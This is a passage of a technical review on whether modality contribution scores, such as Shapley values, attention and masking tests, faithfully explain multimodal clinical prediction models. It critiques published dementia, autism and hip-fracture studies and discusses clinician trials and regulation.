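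Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in 2019 that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation. The best argument for their view is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, so the actual weights may have contributed to a prediction even if other weights could have produced it. They proposed four tests of when attention can serve as an explanation. In one, they trained models to reach similar predictions with different attention, which suggests that attention doesn't always reflect what drives the output.

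Attention also has an advantage over methods that approximate a model from outside, because it is part of the model's calculation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that attention rollout shows how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based methods do. The sceptics' best answer is that routing only partly determines the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that attention can look sensible and correlate with a model's behaviour without causing it, so researchers must intervene to establish cause and effect.

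Recent tests on simulated data suggest that attention is a poor guide to how much a multimodal model relies on each input. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, built a small transformer that combines heart, brain, movement and speech measurements, with a second branch that bypasses attention. Across seven simulated datasets, the average attention to each modality stayed between 24.9% and 25.1%, but the effect of removing a modality ranged from a gain of 0.002 in AUROC to a loss of 0.041. In one dataset, speech carried no information about the outcome but still received 25% of the attention. The rank correlation between attention and the effect of removal averaged 0.07.

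The correlation was higher, at 0.40 and 0.70, in two datasets where the outcome depended on interactions between modalities and the attention branch contributed more to the prediction. Attention may therefore be more informative when the prediction depends on it. The patients were simulated and the model had only 1,119 parameters, so the correlations may not carry over to larger clinical models. The results still show that attention can be almost uniform while the modalities differ greatly in importance.

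Training can also make weights more faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) trains image models to attend to regions that people outlined as relevant. Removing the most attended pixels then reduced the models' confidence more sharply than it did in models trained without this guidance or with an earlier form of it. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that explanations of models made up of several experts did better on similar removal tests when the experts' representations overlapped less, and that assigning each expert a separate role wasn't enough by itself. Two models with the same architecture may therefore need separate checks of whether their weights reflect what they use.

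## How can a contribution score be checked against the model's behaviour?

If a model relies heavily on PET, giving it a patient's PET scan should change its prediction. Researchers can test this by withholding real data and then returning it. They can also try a scoring method on artificial data where they know the right answer, compare it with another method, or retrain the model without the inputs that scored highest. These checks measure different things, so a score can pass one and fail another.

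### Restoring a masked modality

In a restoration test, a researcher masks a modality that is available for a patient, records the model's prediction, then restores the modality and records the prediction again. Kamalov ran this test on the participants with complete data and counted any change in predicted risk of at least 10 percentage points.

| Restored modality | Cases where predicted risk changed by at least 0.10 |
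|---|---|
| Amyloid PET | 26% to 43% |
| Spinal fluid | 22% to 29% |
| MRI | 20% to 26% |
| APOE genotype | 3% to 10% |

The ranges cover the five ways of handling missing data. The model was almost equally accurate with each, yet restoring PET mattered much more often with some than with others. This is probably because restoration measures the difference between the real scan and its substitute. In the earlier example with zeros in place of PET, restoring the scan would move the prediction by 25 points, only 5 of which reflect information in the scan.

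Restoring a missing input tests whether a contribution score describes the model's behaviour accurately, not whether the model's predictions are medically correct. If returning a PET scan raises a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 45%, the model responds to PET, whether or not the patient later develops dementia. This is the right standard for an explanation because even if a model misreads PET scans, an accurate explanation should show that PET changed the prediction. To find out whether the scan helped, a researcher also has to check whether it moved predictions closer to the real outcomes.

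Kamalov's rates also combine cases in which different modalities are still missing. Separating these cases would be more useful for assessing complementarity. If restoring PET often changes the prediction when spinal fluid data is missing but rarely when it is present, the two modalities probably provide overlapping information.

A modality can have a large restoration effect without adding information. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that read images and text. Some of the tasks were mathematical problems presented as both a text and an image with the same content. Either form was enough to solve the problem, but restoring the text changed up to 82% of a model's answers. The median change across models and conditions was 34% for network flow problems and 7% for problems about whether a function is odd or even. The prompts before and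 after restoration also differed, but the effect remained when Javadov and colleagues matched them. The models apparently couldn't read both forms equally well, so the redundant text still changed their answers.

### Classifiers with a known answer

The true contributions in a clinical model are unknown, so researchers can test scoring methods on models built to have known contributions. *Which Modality Decides?* paired pictures of coloured digits with text records containing an unrelated number. One classifier learned to report the digit, which requires only the image, and another learned to report the number, which requires only the text. The table shows how often each scoring method ranked the right modality first on 100 inputs per classifier.

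| Scoring method | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |

Input × gradient multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual features by sampling. If the researchers had used only the image classifier, KernelSHAP would have looked almost perfect. A method that always favours one modality will pass any control where that modality is the right answer, so researchers need a control for each modality.

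The first three methods add up feature scores within each modality, which can favour one modality regardless of how the model behaves. InterSHAP and the paper's own method treat each modality as a single player. The paper's method also scored 100% on both classifiers.

SHAPE, the accuracy-based Shapley method described earlier, attributed 88% of the image classifier's performance to interaction and only 10% to the image, although the text was irrelevant. The substitute for the text may have disrupted the classifier. If the classifier can't recognise a digit without a normal text record, its accuracy will seem to depend on having both image and text. In a clinical study, a researcher could easily mistake this for synergy.

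Some checks are uninformative because they are too easy to pass. The same paper gradually corrupted one modality and found that the modality's share of the attributed contribution fell towards zero while the other's rose. As the paper acknowledges, this is bound to happen once the corruption is complete.

### Planted structure in simulated heart data

Bui and colleagues used a more clinical control. Their models estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A value of 40% or less indicates a type of heart failure. Their software gives three views of what happens when a modality is missing:

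- **Types of failure.** A prediction is correct if it is on the right side of 40% and close to the true value, imprecise if it is on the right side but further away, and critical if it is on the wrong side.
- **Complementarity matrix.** This shows the average error with each modality alone and with each pair. The software also calculates leave-one-out scores, and for each patient it names a "winner", the modality whose removal does the most harm.
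- **Loud and silent failures.** Suppose removing a modality turns a correct classification into a wrong one. The failure is loud if the prediction is near 40%, where a doctor might ask for a second opinion, and silent if it is far away.

They simulated data in which the echocardiogram was strongly informative and the electrocardiogram weakly informative, except in about 18% of patients, whose echocardiogram was useless. Across 12 random seeds, removing the echocardiogram raised the average error by 5.5 points of ejection fraction, while removing the electrocardiogram raised it by 1.8. The echocardiogram had the higher score in all 12 runs.

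The echocardiogram won for 67% of patients, although it was informative for about 82%. The electrocardiogram must therefore have won for many patients whose echocardiogram was informative, perhaps because a prediction from weak data can be close to the truth by luck. The winner for a single patient is thus a noisy measure, even in a simulation.

Losing the more valuable modality was no harder to notice than losing the other. About 31% of the critical failures caused by removing the echocardiogram were silent, compared with about 32% for the electrocardiogram.

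Bui and colleagues call this validation "circular by construction". They put the structure into the data themselves, so finding it again shows that the software works, but not that echocardiograms are more useful in real patients. Real data has no label for which modality mattered to each patient, however, so this check requires a simulation. The model was also a ridge regression, whose output is a sum of separate effects, so the test doesn't show whether the software would detect when a model combines modalities synergistically.

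They also point out that two modalities are too few to attribute errors to a modality patient by patient. With modalities A and B, the leave-one-out scores are

$$v(A,B) - v(B) \quad \text{for A}, \qquad v(A,B) - v(A) \quad \text{for B}$$

A's score is higher than B's exactly when $v(A)$ is higher than $v(B)$. The ranking therefore shows only which modality works better alone, not how the two work together.

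This is why they added the simulated laboratory values. The average error was 9.7 with the echocardiogram alone, 12.9 with the electrocardiogram alone and 13.4 with the laboratory values alone. It was 11.3 with the electrocardiogram and laboratory values together, and about 8.3 with the echocardiogram and either of the others. The echocardiogram ranked first for 125 of the 225 test patients, the electrocardiogram for 56 and the laboratory values for 44.

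The matrix has no entry for a model with no inputs, which a researcher would need to calculate solo scores.

Bui and colleagues then tested a model on 245 real pairs of echocardiograms and electrocardiograms. They set the missing modality's part of the network to zero and did not retrain the model.

| Available inputs | Average error | AUROC for ejection fraction of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.3 | 0.766 |
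| Electrocardiogram only | 18.6 | 0.693 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.1 | 0.750 |

Both modalities have large leave-one-out scores when measured by average error, but this may be weak evidence that they are complementary. Removing the electrocardiogram raised error by 4.9 points but lowered AUROC by only 0.016, a drop that could easily be chance in a single run of this size. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if every prediction shifts by the same amount. Much of the rise in error may therefore come from zeros shifting the predictions, not from losing information in the electrocardiogram. Recalibrating the outputs for each set of inputs would test this.

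Bui and colleagues present these figures as a test of whether their pipeline runs on real data. They had not yet produced the three views for real patients.

### Agreement with another score

Another way to check a score is to compare it with one that researchers already trust. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, did this for 16 methods that produce heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. The model graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan. For each method, they ranked the scan types by the sum of their positive heatmap values and compared this ranking with one based on Shapley values.

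Agreement was often good, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for input × gradient and 0.80 for guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method. Four scan types form six pairs, and ranking one pair in the wrong order gives a correlation of 0.67. Three methods produced the same heatmap for every scan type, so they could not be used to rank the scan types.

Jin and colleagues calculated the Shapley values, their standard for judging heatmaps, by measuring the model's accuracy with zeros in place of the missing scans. If the zeros disrupted the network, the Shapley values would reflect the disruption, and a heatmap that correctly ignored it would score worse. The standard therefore had the same weakness that researchers might want to detect in the methods they were testing. Even a method that also used zeros, to replace regions of the scans, had a correlation of only 0.27 with the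 Shapley values.

Their second standard is better because it doesn't require a missing scan. They generated artificial tumours whose shape always matched the correct grade on one scan type, T1 with contrast, and matched it 70% of the time on another, FLAIR. After training a model, they tested it on images where the two scans conflicted. It followed the contrast scan 99% of the time and never followed FLAIR, even though FLAIR was informative. A model may therefore ignore information planted in the data, so a researcher has to check the trained model before treating the planted structure as the right answer.

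With this model, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tumour on the contrast scan. Guided backpropagation did best, but only 49% of its weight on that scan fell on the tumour. The figure was 23% for input × gradient, which had agreed best with the Shapley ranking, so a method can rank the modalities correctly and still highlight the wrong areas within them.

Agreement between separately trained models is weaker evidence about any one of them. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) compared its contribution scores with Shapley values from two other models, and the modality rankings largely agreed on ADNI and a second dataset. This agreement suggests that the ranking reflects something in the data, but it can't show complementarity, because the redundant, independent and synergistic models described earlier would agree perfectly.

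### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that a method ranks as most important with an average value, in both the training and the test images, and then trains a new model. A faster fall in accuracy as more pixels are replaced indicates a better ranking.

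The researchers retrained the model because most of the drop in accuracy after removing inputs can come from the altered inputs being unfamiliar. Their image classifier was 76.7% accurate on complete photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a model trained on such images reached 63.5%.

ROAR, however, tests something different from restoration. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model may rely on different inputs from the original. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* adds that ROAR concerns the variables that matter to a model's accuracy, not those behind any specific prediction.

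Redundancy is another problem, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that, as a result, ROAR can favour an importance map that describes the model no better than another. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

Blurring leads ROAR to remove connected regions instead of scattered pixels, whose information is often duplicated in neighbouring pixels. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained model was 71% accurate with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% accurate with a single random rectangle of the same area removed.

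Whole modalities could have the same effect. If PET and spinal fluid carry the same information, a ranking that places them next to each other will produce a sudden fall in accuracy when the second one is removed. A ranking that places them far apart will look worse, even if it describes the original model more accurately.

Still, retraining is the right test for a claim about the data, such as whether the other modalities are enough without PET.

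### Variation between patients and training runs

A contribution score is an estimate, and a chart without intervals can make small differences look important. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* calculates a range for each modality's Shapley value that depends on the patient's characteristics. The method has four steps:

1. Split the data in half, and use the first half to train a separate model for every subset of modalities.
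2. For each patient in the second half, calculate Shapley values. The value of a subset is how much it reduces the prediction error compared with having no inputs.
3. Use these values to fit two curves that estimate, from a patient's characteristics, a low and a high limit for each modality's Shapley value.
4. For a new patient, report the range between the two curves.

Calculating the new patient's own Shapley values would require the real outcome, which is not yet known. The theory guarantees that the ranges contain the true values for roughly the intended share of new patients, such as 90%, with a correction for the smoothing of the curves. The guarantee holds for patients from the same population and from some populations with a different mix of patients.

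The ranges describe how a modality's value differs between patients for one set of trained models. They don't show how much the value would change if the models were retrained. Because each subset has its own model, the ranges don't describe any single model.

The paper applied the method to 557 ADNI participants, predicting a cognitive score from amyloid, tau and MRI measurements. It also tested whether each modality contributed positively in various groups. For carriers of APOE ε4, the p-values for amyloid and MRI were both 1.00, and the paper suggests that the genotype already accounts for much of the variation. But the test is one-sided, so a p-value this close to 1 means that the average estimated contribution was clearly negative rather than near zero. The test also treats many outputs of one fitted curve as independent observations, which makes results in either direction look more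 certain than they are.

Repeating a calculation measures only the variation caused by what changes between runs. *Which Modality Decides?* ran its explanations with three random seeds on the same classifiers, so its small standard deviations show that the explanations were stable, but not that a retrained classifier would get the same scores. To measure variation from both training and the choice of test patients, researchers can train the model several times, draw random samples of the test patients for each trained model, and recalculate every score. To compare two scores, they should calculate the difference within each sample, because both scores come from the same patients and their errors may be related.

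### A protocol for testing complementarity

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether PET and spinal fluid are complementary in a dementia model that always has the patient's other data. The value function could be the improvement in the average log score (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true outcome) over having neither test. The table shows three hypothetical results, in hundredths of a nat.

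| | Mostly unique information | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET alone (solo score) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spinal fluid alone (solo score) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| PET's leave-one-out score | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Spinal fluid's leave-one-out score | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Interaction | −1 | −5 | +6 |

To find out which column the model belongs in, the researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Before calculating any scores, choose the patients, the value function and the smallest improvement that would matter. Use patients who have both tests, and keep the trained model fixed.
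2. Calculate the solo scores, leave-one-out scores and interaction with several substitutes, such as the mean, a learned token and values imputed from the patient's other data. Include the one that the hospital would use.
3. Repeat the calculation across training runs and samples of patients to get an interval for each score.
4. If the study also reports Shapley values for individual patients, calculate them against both an average input and a background sample. Don't count credit for a missing test as evidence if it appears with only one reference.
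5. Restore PET when spinal fluid is present, and again when it is missing. Record how far each prediction moves and whether it moves closer to the real outcome.
6. Run the same analysis on planted controls.

The simulator in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) is a useful starting point for the controls. It builds each modality from a signal that both share, a signal of its own, and batch effects (technical differences between groups of samples), and the researcher chooses which of these determine the outcome. An outcome that depends only on the shared signal gives a redundant control, and one that depends on both separate signals gives a control with unique information. If none of them affects the outcome, any contribution to performance must come from noise or the substitute. A synergistic control needs an additional rule, such as an XOR of the two separate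 signals, and the researcher must check that the model has learned it.

The results would support complementarity if both leave-one-out scores and their intervals stay above the chosen minimum with every reasonable substitute, and if restoring either test improves predictions even when the other is present. A clearly positive interaction suggests complementarity from synergy, while a value near zero suggests mostly unique information, though redundancy and synergy could also be cancelling each other out.

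The two tests are not complementary in this model if either one's leave-one-out score stays below the minimum, with an interval narrow enough to rule out a useful improvement. If that test has a high solo score, it is redundant. If its solo score is also low, the model gains little from it. To draw either conclusion about the tests themselves, rather than this model, the researcher would need to train separate models with neither test, each one alone, and both.

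The experiment is inconclusive if the answer changes with the substitute, the analysis gets the planted controls wrong, or the intervals are too wide. The intervals could well be too wide in a group like Kamalov's, where only 91 people developed dementia.

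## How are these scores used to justify trust in clinical models?

Clinical papers usually make a simpler argument than this protocol would allow. They argue that clinicians can trust a model because it weighs its inputs much as a doctor would and relies more on the remaining ones when some are missing. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can use the right inputs but interpret them incorrectly, or rely more on the remaining inputs but extract too little information from them.

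Papers often make the link to trust explicit. Van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues (2024) write in *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case*, which covers predicting deaths after hip-fracture surgery, that "models are required to be explainable to gain the trust of clinicians". *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* (2026), which presents an Oxford method for detecting abnormal hip development, suggests that contributions "may help clinicians trust the model's predictions".

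Other papers use the scores as evidence that modalities are complementary or necessary:

- Nguyen, Woods and colleagues (2026), in *APOEFormer*, predict whether a person carries APOE ε4 from brain scans, blood tests, gut bacteria and other data. They interpret a high score for gut bacteria as "indicating they are complementary with other features".
- Prity, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, predict autism from functional MRI and behavioural data. The two receive similar credit, and the paper concludes that "both modalities provide complementary information".
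- Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, introduced HAIM, an early large-scale study of hospital data. They write that their scores demonstrate "the necessity of multimodal inputs".

These scores measure different things, so they support different claims.

| Model | Score | Reference or substitute | What the score can support |
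|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-fracture deaths | Shapley values for the prediction | Data from the training patients | How each modality moves this model's predictions |
| APOE ε4 status | Shapley values for the prediction | A list of zeros for each modality | How predictions differ from those for an all-zero input |
| Autism | Shapley values for the prediction, over 128 internal numbers | Base prediction of 50%; the model reconstructs a missing modality from the other | Which internal numbers move the prediction |
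| HAIM | Shapley values for the AUROC of separately trained models | No substitute; an AUROC of 0.5 for no inputs | How useful each modality is to newly trained models, on average |

### Credit without better predictions

The hip-fracture study included 1,669 patients aged 71 or over, 131 of whom died within 30 days. The model received patient records, hip and chest X-rays, vital signs during surgery and a list of drugs given during surgery.

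| Input | Share of credit | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 70.3% | 0.78 |
| Vital signs | 10.4% | 0.49 |
| Chest X-ray | 7.3% | 0.50 |
| Hip X-ray | 7.0% | 0.50 |

The drugs received 5% of the credit. The X-rays and vital signs together received about a quarter, although none of them alone predicted death better than guessing. An input that is useless alone can still help in combination, but the full model's AUROC was 0.78, the same as for patient records alone. The model may instead have learned chance patterns, since van de Beld and colleagues report overfitting in the models that used patient records or vital signs.

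They recognise that the data from surgery didn't significantly improve predictions. A clinician who saw only the chart of contributions might reasonably think the X-rays and vital signs had made the model more reliable.

The predicted probabilities are also misleading. For one patient, the explanation starts from the average prediction of 36.2% and ends at 80.7%, with the records adding 46 points. The patient's need for help moving from bed to chair raised the predicted risk most, which a doctor would find plausible. But the predictions are inflated because the researchers gave deaths and survivals equal total weight during training, although only 7.8% of patients in the study died. If this were the only distortion, an output of 80.7% would correspond to a risk of about 26%. Even if the Shapley values divide the 80.7% perfectly among the inputs, it would be wrong to give the patient that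 figure as their risk.

Nguyen and colleagues' score for gut bacteria has a similar problem. Their test sets contained equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The model with only gut bacteria data was also 50% accurate, yet gut bacteria had the third-highest Shapley score of the eight modalities. This might reflect synergy with other modalities, but the model could also be responding to noise. Comparing the full model with one trained without gut bacteria data would be a better test of whether the data help.

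Even that comparison would be inconclusive with only 23 participants. After averaging predictions for people tested more than once, the full model classified 18 correctly, while always answering "non-carrier" would get 14 right, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The average accuracy of 75% comes from ten runs with four test participants each. The paper calls these runs "selected", and the run numbers go up to 19. If the selection depended on the results, 75% would be too high.

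### Plausible rankings from impossible inputs

APOEFormer turns each modality into a vector and scales it to length 1. The Shapley values use a vector of zeros as their reference, which no real patient could produce because its length is 0. The scores may therefore include missingness bias.

The scores for individual blood measurements have a related problem. Nguyen and colleagues set each measurement to zero before standardising it, then recorded the change in the prediction. Suppose one measurement averages 90 with a standard deviation of 15, and another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is six standard deviations below the first average but only one below the second, so the first measurement will usually look more important even if the model is equally sensitive to both.

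Creatinine had the largest effect of any metabolite, but a living person's creatinine is never close to zero. The paper connects creatinine to energy metabolism and neurodegeneration. It also cites studies linking Alzheimer's disease to kidney function, liver enzymes, platelets and inflammation. With so many possible links, almost any ranking of blood tests could look medically sensible, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that the model works as a doctor would expect.

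### Dividing a shared representation

Prity and colleagues combine scans and behavioural data in a transformer that produces 128 numbers for each person. They calculate a Shapley value for each number, then use gradients in the part of the model that reconstructs missing data to assign the number to the modality it is mainly associated with.

This can exaggerate small differences. If a number depends 51% on the scan and 49% on behaviour, the scan gets all the credit for it. The overall split was 52.3% for scans and 47.7% for behavioural data. Assigning 67 of the 128 numbers to scans and 61 to behaviour, with equal credit for each number, would give these percentages. The match may be a coincidence, but a nearly even split could come from the assignment rule alone.

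The paper's performance results are better evidence of complementarity. AUROC was 0.812 with scans alone, 0.798 with behavioural data alone and 0.876 with both, so adding either modality to the other improved performance. But the behavioural data include scores from ADOS and ADI-R, two assessments clinicians use to diagnose autism, so the model's inputs contained some of the evidence behind the diagnosis it was predicting. The results therefore don't show how much a scan would help before anyone had done those assessments.

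When behavioural data were missing, reconstructing them from the scan raised AUROC from 0.812 to 0.845. The reconstruction can't contain new information about the person, because the model produced it from the scan. It may help the model use the scan better, but crediting the reconstructed behaviour separately would be phantom attribution.

The paper also tests the model when all female participants lack scans. AUROC was 0.821, which the paper describes as reasonable performance in a worst case. However, the table lists 1,812 participants for this test, exactly the number of males in the dataset. This may be the number of participants who still had scans, but if it is the size of the test group, the result doesn't show how well the model works for women without scans.

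The other two models provide even less evidence about missing modalities. Nguyen and colleagues had every modality for all 23 participants. Van de Beld and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't make a prediction without the X-rays or vital signs. It can run without a drug record, but it treats a missing record as if the patient had received no drugs during surgery.

### Scores that need no substitute

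HAIM avoids substitutes by training a separate model for each combination of data sources. Soenksen and colleagues trained 14,324 models to predict ten chest conditions, length of stay and death within 48 hours. Images contributed most to diagnosing the chest conditions, while time series, such as repeated vital signs and laboratory tests, contributed most to predicting length of stay and death.

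Like other scores from retrained models, these can help a hospital decide which data to collect for a new model, but they can't predict how an existing model will behave without an X-ray. They also don't establish that multimodal inputs are necessary. The paper reports improvements of 6% to 33% over the average single-source model, but a hospital would want to know whether multimodal models beat the best single-source model.

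Performance improved less with each added modality, which the paper attributes to redundancy. But the AUROC scale also causes diminishing returns. Suppose two tests each have an AUROC of 0.80 and make independent errors. If their results are normally distributed, combining them gives an AUROC of about 0.88. The first test adds 0.30 to the chance level of 0.50, while the second adds only 0.08, even though it isn't redundant.

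The Oxford method instead builds the contributions into the model. *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* reports that this performs at least as well as established fusion methods. If a model calculates its decision from the reported contributions, researchers don't need to estimate them afterwards.

But a prediction can be wrong even when the contributions are exact. If two inputs contain the same warning sign and the model counts both in full, the chart will describe the calculation correctly, but the predicted risk will be too high.

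### Lowering confidence when a modality is missing

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues use contribution scores to adjust the uncertainty estimates of their Alzheimer's model, NITROGEN. They raise the estimates more when the missing modalities are more important.

To measure importance, they shuffle one feature at a time among patients and record the change in the model's log loss. Let $p_{i,f}$ be the change for patient $i$ and feature $f$. The importance of modality $k$, with features $F_k$, is

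$$I_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{f \in F_k}|p_{i,f}|, \qquad \tilde I_k = \frac{I_k}{\sum_j I_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients and $\tilde I_k$ is the modality's share of the total. The model's original uncertainty is the entropy of its predicted probability $p$, which runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for a 50% risk:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The adjusted uncertainty is

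$$H_{\text{adj}} = H\Big(1 + \beta \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} \tilde I_k\Big)$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.4 and withhold any prediction with an adjusted uncertainty above 0.9. If nothing is missing, they withhold predicted risks between about 32% and 68%. If the missing modalities account for a quarter of the total importance, the range widens to about 25–75%.

The adjustment has little effect on confident predictions. Even if every modality were missing, the system would still accept predicted risks below about 16% or above about 84%. The adjustment therefore offers little protection against a model that becomes confidently wrong when data are missing.

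On 882 validation records, the model was 86.2% accurate at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. Using the original uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold raised accuracy to 89.3% on the remaining records, and using the adjusted uncertainty raised it to 90.0%. The adjustment led to 18 more predictions being withheld, and the published figures imply that 11 of these were correct and 7 were wrong.

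The researchers call this improvement modest. They also chose $\beta$ using the same 882 records, so the result may be optimistic. A slightly stricter limit on the original uncertainty might have worked just as well, because it would also have withheld more predictions.

#### Redundant partners

Each importance score is measured while the other inputs are available, but the adjustment adds the scores together when several inputs are missing. The three models of A, B and C from earlier show why this can fail. The table uses leave-one-out scores as the importance scores and sets $\beta$ to 0.4.

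| | Redundant | Independent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost without A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value lost without A and B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Increase in uncertainty without A | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Increase in uncertainty without A and B | 27% | 32% | 34% |

Compared with losing A alone, losing both A and B doubles the adjustment to the stated uncertainty in both models. But the damage quadruples in the redundant model and rises by only a third in the synergistic one. If A and B were exact copies and the model could use either equally well, both would have an importance of zero. The stated uncertainty would then not increase if both were lost, even if nothing else could replace them.

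The same problem can occur within a modality, as with overlapping patches of an X-ray. NITROGEN's spinal fluid data include two measurements of the protein tau, and both may look unimportant if they carry similar information.

Averaging over features also penalises large modalities. Suppose an MRI has 100 features with an importance of 0.002 each, and genotype has one feature with an importance of 0.02. The MRI features add up to 0.2, ten times the importance of genotype, but their average is only a tenth of it.

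Finally, missing data can lower a modality's measured importance. Spinal fluid data were missing from 70.1% of the ADNI records and were the only systematically missing modality. At that rate, shuffling replaces one missing entry with another in about 49% of records and one real measurement with another in only about 9%. Spinal fluid data could therefore be very informative for the people who have them and still receive a low average importance.

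It would be more direct to measure the model's errors separately for each combination of missing modalities. Researchers could mask A and B together in patients who have both, then correct the predicted probabilities using the real outcomes. This would account for redundancy without inferring it from individual importance scores. It would also avoid counting the loss twice, which Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues acknowledge the adjustment does if the model's original uncertainty already reflects the missing data.

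### Does complementarity show up as accuracy?

If modalities are complementary and a model uses them well, it should outperform a well-trained model that uses only the best modality. Rheude and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, four of them medical. They reimplemented 19 published fusion methods and compared them with models that use the best single modality and with a simple transformer that combines all modalities.

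They tuned every method under a common protocol and treated differences of less than 1% as negligible. No published method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the simple transformer by 1% or more. The simple transformer had a 53% probability of beating the best single modality and a 41% probability of losing to it. The most promising published method had about a 72% probability of beating the best single modality.

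The results were similar when inputs were missing. On laboratory tests, X-rays and electrocardiograms from MIMIC, three methods designed for missing modalities didn't reliably outperform the simple transformer at any missing rate, although the transformer just ignored the missing tokens.

Weak evaluation may explain why earlier papers reported more encouraging results. Among the surveyed papers, 82% compared their method with single-modality models, but none met the study's standard for tuning or tested statistical significance. For example, AUG originally appeared better than many alternatives at recognising emotions from video and sound, but the model was chosen using the test set, and some people appeared in both the training and test data. After Rheude and colleagues corrected these problems and tuned the methods, the simple transformer matched or exceeded AUG.

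The study's results are a good reason to ask for a tuned single-modality comparison before accepting contribution scores as evidence that a clinical model benefits from more data. They don't show that combining modalities is useless. The study excluded early fusion and large-scale pretraining, and its tuning started from settings that worked well for the simple transformer. Averages across nine datasets can also hide a task where two modalities are strongly complementary.

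### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a prediction for an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight part of an X-ray without showing what the model found there, so doctors may supply their own interpretation. A chart that attributes 40% of a prediction to PET has the same weakness. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation as a better basis for trust, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

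In a 2022 reply, Sandeep Reddy defended explainability as important for clinicians and patients despite the limits of current methods. Julia Amann and colleagues took a middle position the same year in *To explain or not to explain?*, arguing that the value of an explanation depends on the system's role, its users and how well researchers have validated the system. The best argument for explanations is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide whether to rely on one prediction. An explanation could show, for example, that the model misread a scan. Researchers can test whether doctors notice such errors.

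In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI predictions, with and without explanations, affected clinicians' accuracy. In this randomised study, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The small benefit of explaining the biased model was not statistically significant, so the explanations did little to protect clinicians from bad predictions.

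Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In a 2024 study of melanoma diagnosis by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI more when it explained its predictions, but they were not significantly more accurate than when the same AI gave no explanations.

Both studies used explanations of images, so modality scores might work differently. A good experiment would randomly assign clinicians to see a prediction alone, with modality scores, or with a plain statement of which tests are missing and how accurate the model is without them. It should include cases where the model is wrong, because higher trust is harmful there.

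### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers describe how they handled missing data and how users should deal with poor-quality or unavailable inputs when applying the model. None of its 27 main items requires a contribution score. For a hospital with no PET scanner, instructions for using the model without PET would be more useful than a chart of PET's average importance.

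US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that processes MRI scans would normally be regulated as a device, however well it explains its output. For software that might qualify, Food and Drug Administration guidance revised in January 2026 recommends telling clinicians about relevant unknowns such as missing inputs. A statement that "blood tests contributed 40%" probably wouldn't be enough for a clinician to review a recommendation independently.

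The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Developers of high-risk systems must make the output interpretable enough for users to apply it appropriately, but the Act doesn't prescribe Shapley values or any other method. The instructions must also describe the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which seem to include a missing modality.

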